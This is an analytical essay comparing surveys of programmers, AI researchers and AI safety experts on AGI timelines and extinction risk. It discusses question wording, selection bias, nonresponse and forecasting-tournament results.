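The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The 15% who trusted the off switch were only three or four people. If all seven safety researchers knew about scalable oversight and none of them trusted the off switch, the figure for everyone else who knew about it would be a little over 20%. That is still below 41%, but with fewer than 20 people in that group, the difference could be due to chance.

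Even a strong link between knowledge and concern would not show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Someone who thinks AI will always be a tool has little reason to look up instrumental convergence. Colleagues could also matter, since a student who joins a safety research group will learn its vocabulary and probably pick up some of its opinions, whether or not the vocabulary itself changes anyone's mind.

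The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people worry because they don't understand how AI works. Neither conclusion follows from a correlation alone.

Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no significant effect, and respondents reacted similarly to the different texts.

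This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect. Five minutes of reading is also very different from the years a safety researcher spends on the subject. A better test would give a randomly chosen group of researchers a full course on AI safety and compare their views a year later with those of researchers who weren't chosen.

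### People who chose to work on the risks

Survey results depend even more on who answers when the organiser seeks out people with an interest in risk. In a survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026), 272 international experts on AI risk judged that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. They can hardly have meant extinction, because a 10% risk every five years until 2100 would add up to almost 80%, far more than even very worried people tend to give for extinction.

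In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risks asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's answer to most of AI Impacts' questions.

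The summit question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so some of the gap comes from the wording. But most of it is probably due to selection. The organisers invited people who work on existential risks, and someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at one in a thousand is likely to work on something else.

Selection can produce a gap like this without anyone changing their mind. If 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 25%, the median is 2%. If half of the worried researchers but only 1% of the others attend a summit, the attendees will be 50 worried researchers and nine unworried ones, and their median will be 25%.

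The safety leaders could still be right. Some may have become concerned by studying the problem, in which case their estimates deserve extra weight. Others were probably worried before they began. The survey can't separate the two groups, but either way, 25% is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

The attendees also expected AGI early, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The early date probably reflects selection too, because people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to work on its dangers now.

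Yet their priorities didn't closely match their fears. When the organisers asked which risks deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 slightly favoured spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself.

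## Programmers and AI researchers side by side

Programmers seem less worried than AI researchers according to one 2023 survey and far more worried according to another, probably because the questions differed. JetBrains found that 19% of programmers worried about hostile AGI, while between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. But the AI engineers in Amplify's survey gave an average p(doom) of 40%, two to four times the researchers' averages.

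The table lists the main surveys. For AAAI and Field, the year is the year of publication.

| Survey | Population | Respondents | Question | Type of answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2018 | Programmers | About 70,000 | Most dangerous aspect of AI | Forced choice of four | 28% picked the singularity; random picking would give 25% |
| Packt, 2018 | Programmers | 2,869 | AGI within 30 years | Share who believed it | 47% |
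| JetBrains, 2023 | Programmers | Unknown share of 26,348 | Worried that AGI will be hostile | Agreement scale | 19% agreed, 43% disagreed |
| Amplify, 2023 | AI engineers and similar | Up to 841 | p(doom), undefined | Probability | Average of 40% |
| Devographics, 2025 | Web developers | Up to about 4,000 | AI poses an existential risk | Agreement scale | Mostly neutral, leaning slightly towards disagreement |
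| Devographics, 2025 | Web developers | Up to about 4,000 | AGI within ten years | Agreement scale | Split |
| Amplify, 2026 | AI engineers and similar | Up to 1,048 | A leading company will declare AGI within five years | Agreement scale | 67% agreed |
| JetBrains, 2026 | Programmers | Up to 28,945 | AI will eventually replace developers completely | Share who believed it | Nearly 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI researchers | 352 in total | Date of HLMI | Probabilities and years | 50% chance by 2061 |
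| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI researchers | 559 | HLMI has extremely bad effects | Probability | Median 5%; 48% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | 1,714 | Date of HLMI | Probabilities and years | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | 299 | Argument for an intelligence explosion | Range of probabilities | Median "about even chance" |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | 661 to 1,321 per wording | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | Probability | Median 5% or 10%, mean 14% to 19% |
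| UCL, 2024 | AI researchers, broadly defined | 3,718 | Greatest worry about AI | Own words | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| AAAI, 2025 | AI researchers and students | Perhaps 150 to 260 | Scaling current approaches will produce AGI | Likelihood scale | 76% thought it unlikely |
| Field, 2025 | AI experts | 111 | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agreement scale | 77% agreed |
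| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts, half of them by weight not technical | 339 in its first three surveys | When most panellists will agree that AGI exists | Probabilities and years | 80% chance before 2100; median year 2050 if so |

### When AGI will arrive

Packt reported a share of people and AI Impacts reported a date, but the two can be compared if we assume that developers told Packt they believed in AGI within 30 years when they thought it more likely than not. Slightly under half said they believed this, so the median developer would have expected the chance of AGI to reach 50% soon after 2048. The median researcher in 2016, answering the most similar question, gave 2057.

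The web developers surveyed in 2025 were split over whether AGI would arrive by 2035. If the split was roughly even, their median date was around 2035. The researchers' combined forecast from 2023 was 2047, and the LEAP panel's was the late 2050s.

Programmers expected AGI sooner in both comparisons, which is some evidence of a real difference. But the researchers were forecasting a demanding, defined milestone. Packt gave no definition, and Devographics asked about "real" thinking machines. In 2016, moving from all tasks to all occupations pushed the researchers' own date back by 77 years, so a gap of about ten years could easily come from the definitions. (Amplify's 67% doesn't belong in this comparison, because it concerns what a company will announce.)

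### Whether AI endangers humanity

The 19% in JetBrains' survey is compatible with programmers and researchers having exactly the same views. Among AI Impacts' 2022 respondents, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and about 9% gave them at least a 50% chance. The programmers' 19% lies between those figures, so the same share of researchers could have agreed with JetBrains' statement about hostile AGI, depending on how likely a disaster must seem before people say they are worried about it, which nobody knows.

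The web developers' answers are also hard to compare with those of AI experts, because the two groups responded to different statements. Most of the developers did not agree that AI poses an existential risk, while 77% of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably disagree with the first statement and agree with the second.

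Only Amplify and AI Impacts asked the two groups for numbers. The AI engineers' 40% is higher than the mean of 34% among safety leaders at a 2026 summit on existential risks. People who build customer-service assistants are unlikely to be more pessimistic than people who chose to work on preventing catastrophe, so the 40% is probably high in large part because the engineers' survey didn't define doom.

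### No common questionnaire

No published survey of programmers appears to include AI Impacts' question about the argument for an intelligence explosion, so programmers' views on progress beyond human-level AI can't be compared with researchers' views. The closest results concern earlier steps in the argument. In 2026, for example, 71% of Amplify's respondents expected AI to generate novel research within five years, but someone could expect that and still think progress will never speed up tenfold.

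No one seems to have put identical questions to a sample of programmers and a sample of AI researchers. Field came closest, with a survey in which academics and "industry engineers or researchers" rated the same nine statements. The industry group was slightly more inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but less inclined to think safety work wastes time (an average of 1.86 against 2.29 on the five-point scale). Both differences may be due to chance, because the industry group was so small that two averages would have to differ by roughly 0.7 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Most of the people invited had published at a leading machine-learning conference, so even the engineers were not typical programmers.

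Pew Research Center has made a sound comparison of this kind, but between the American public and AI experts. In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults from a randomly recruited panel, and it surveyed AI experts separately. The same panel would not be much use for studying programmers. If one American adult in a hundred writes software for a living, a sample of that size would include about 54 programmers, with a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points.

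### How much the wording could explain

The most striking evidence that wording affects answers comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when the question format changed. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the experiment, describes it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

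The institute recruited 912 graduates online and asked them for the probability of various disasters by 2100. The median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a tossed coin landing on tails (1 in 2) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X".

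| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. People who see many tiny probabilities may also give a tiny one because the question seems to call for it. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger points out that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities or just trying to say the risk is very low.

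A percentage can also mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and said the probability was not zero but maybe 15%.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters, who might be harder to sway because many already had settled views. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, says that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who had not. She would expect them to give lower probabilities if careful thought made estimates fall sharply.

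The effect probably matters most for low answers, such as the researchers' median of 5%, and much less for an AI engineer who writes 80%.

Definitions can greatly affect forecasts of AGI too. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which Hadshar analysed in a post written with its staff, the median expert gave a 45.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament used a definition that required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly, and the median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2070. Only 12 to 14 experts answered the first question, compared with 59 for the second, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

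A change of definition doesn't always matter so much. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, found that the American public and AI researchers gave different dates for high-level machine intelligence, but the two groups had been given different definitions of it. *High-level machine intelligence* reports similar results from a July 2017 pilot survey, which used the researchers' definition with a different sample of Americans. The different definitions were therefore probably not the main reason for the gap. Nobody has run the same check on programmers.

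Question wording could account for every difference between programmers and researchers in the table. It is the best-supported explanation, because experiments and split samples have directly shown that it can produce larger gaps.

### Why the dates of the surveys matter less

Timing cannot explain the most striking disagreement. JetBrains, Amplify and AI Impacts all ran surveys in 2023, the last two at almost the same time. Respondents had all seen ChatGPT, and the public statements about extinction had come out before Amplify and AI Impacts asked for probabilities.

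When the surveys were run is a more plausible explanation for some of the difference over AGI. The researchers' date for HLMI came 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Devographics didn't survey web developers until early 2025. If the researchers' forecasts had kept moving at even half that speed, much of the gap between 2047 and 2035 would have closed by then. But the LEAP panel answered in 2026 and still gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents, so newer forecasts aren't always earlier.

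The timing of the surveys can't explain the difference in the older comparison. Packt asked its question in 2018, and researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 forecast almost identical dates.

### What 15% of the researchers can tell us about the other 85%

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 AI researchers to a survey, 150 reply, and 75 of those say yes to some question. The organiser reports 50%. Without any assumption about the 850 who did not reply, the true share of the 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.5%, if they would all have said no, to 92.5%, if they would all have said yes.

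The range is 85 points wide because 85% of those invited did not reply. A bigger survey with the same response rate, such as 15,000 replies from 100,000 invitations, would give the same range. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, so the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6% to 91%.

Both extremes are very unlikely, because each would require everyone who did not reply to the invitation to hold the same opinion, and this group disagrees about a lot. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on evidence or assumptions about those people.

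Organisers can get some of that evidence from public records. Women were underrepresented among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, but correcting for this would change the overall result of a question by less than one percentage point, even if the share saying yes were 20 points lower among women than men. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. AI Impacts reports that they gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a representative sample might have been slightly more worried. But such corrections assume, for example, that women who didn't respond think like the women who did, so strictly speaking the corrections don't narrow the range.

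In 2022, 8% to 9% of the people contacted responded to the early invitations, and several reminders raised the response rate to about 17%. An analyst could also compare the answers of early and late respondents. If they were similar, it would be more reasonable to think that people who never responded held similar views too.

The most convincing evidence would come from getting some of the people who didn't reply to answer. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 for this reason. In the example, the organiser could pick 200 of the 850 at random and offer them a large fee. If 160 replied and 80 of them said yes, the share of the 200 who would say yes would be between 40% and 60%, depending on the other 40. If the 200 are typical of the 850, the true share among all 1,000 would be between 41.5% and 58.5%. Apart from sampling error, this would shrink the range from 85 points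 to 17.

A few refusals show that opinions affect who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, the critic of AI Impacts' questions, declined to take the survey after reading them, according to Scientific American. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join the 2022 tournament because they didn't think the risks were serious. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend their time reducing the risks. These two kinds of refusal would bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is more common.

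The calculation gives no useful range for opt-in surveys of programmers. Even if the world had only ten million programmers, the 70,000 or so who answered Stack Overflow's question would be 0.7% of them, and the share of all programmers who would pick the singularity could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.5%, depending on how the rest would answer. The organiser of an opt-in survey also can't study the people who did not reply, because it doesn't know who they are.

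Recruitment alone seems unlikely to explain the AI engineers' high p(doom). Suppose that a fifth of all AI engineers put it at 80% and the rest at 5%, for a mean of 20%, close to the researchers' mean for loss of control. The worried fifth would have to be about three and a half times as likely to answer the survey as the others to produce an average of 40%. That difference seems too large for a survey whose invitation did not mention catastrophe, though a smaller bias could have combined with the vague wording to raise the average.

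### Surveys that recorded respondents' occupations

A survey of a wider population that records people's occupations can avoid some of these problems, because everyone is asked the same questions at the same time. Three such surveys come close to being useful.

GovAI asked Americans whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat the median human at almost every economically relevant task. GovAI's *Executive summary* reports that 45% of people with computer science or programming experience were in favour, compared with 23% of everyone else. In the experienced group, 58% supported developing AI in general, according to *General attitudes toward AI*.

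Overall support for high-level machine intelligence was 31%, and the two groups' figures average out to that only if roughly a third of respondents had "experience," so the category must have covered far more than professional programmers. Some of the 22-point gap arises because men and people with higher incomes are more likely to have such experience. Support was 14 points higher among men than among women, and 23 points higher in households earning over $100,000 than in those earning under $30,000. A person can support building such machines and still fear them, so the higher support among people with computing experience doesn't show that they are unworried.

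Pew Research Center's *Workers' views on the risk of AI to their jobs* breaks down answers by industry. Workers in information and technology saw more help than harm from AI, but the question was about their own jobs, not superintelligent AI. The breakdown also doesn't isolate programmers, since technology companies employ salespeople and banks employ programmers.

The third source is the annual reader survey of Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author often writes about AI risk. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took part and about 5,500 of them agreed to make their answers public. The summary doesn't break down views on AI by occupation, but if the public data include both, anyone could compare programmers with AI researchers who answered the same questions in the same weeks.

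The readers are very unusual, however. Only 7.4% had a favourable view of Donald Trump shortly after he won a presidential election. Almost 75% were from six English-speaking countries, according to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten. Programmers and researchers who read the same blog have also seen many of the same arguments about AI, so they probably disagree less than the two professions do in general.

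Even within this audience, the most vocal people were unrepresentative. Commenters on the blog often demanded severe punishments for crime, but 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. The written comments in Stack Overflow's 2018 survey may also be unrepresentative of its respondents.

### Does knowing more about AI change people's minds?

The evidence doesn't show that knowing more about AI has a consistent effect on concern, so AI researchers' greater knowledge may not explain any real difference between them and most programmers. Machine-learning specialists in Stack Overflow's survey seem to have chosen the singularity less often than other developers, while the people in Field's survey who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. These are different kinds of knowledge, and programmers who take up AI often learn how to build it without learning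 the arguments about its dangers.

In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments, with prizes for the most useful explanations. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times as high. If the disagreement had come mainly from facts that one side knew and the other did not, four months of discussion should have reduced it more.

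The two sides disagreed much less about AI's abilities. The experts' median date for an AI system that could pass a list of difficult tests was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The most and least worried thirds of the forecasters also made similar short-term predictions. The main disputes were over whether people would manage to align advanced AI systems and whether they would hold back from using dangerous ones. A programmer may therefore learn a great deal about what AI can do but little that would settle how dangerous it is.
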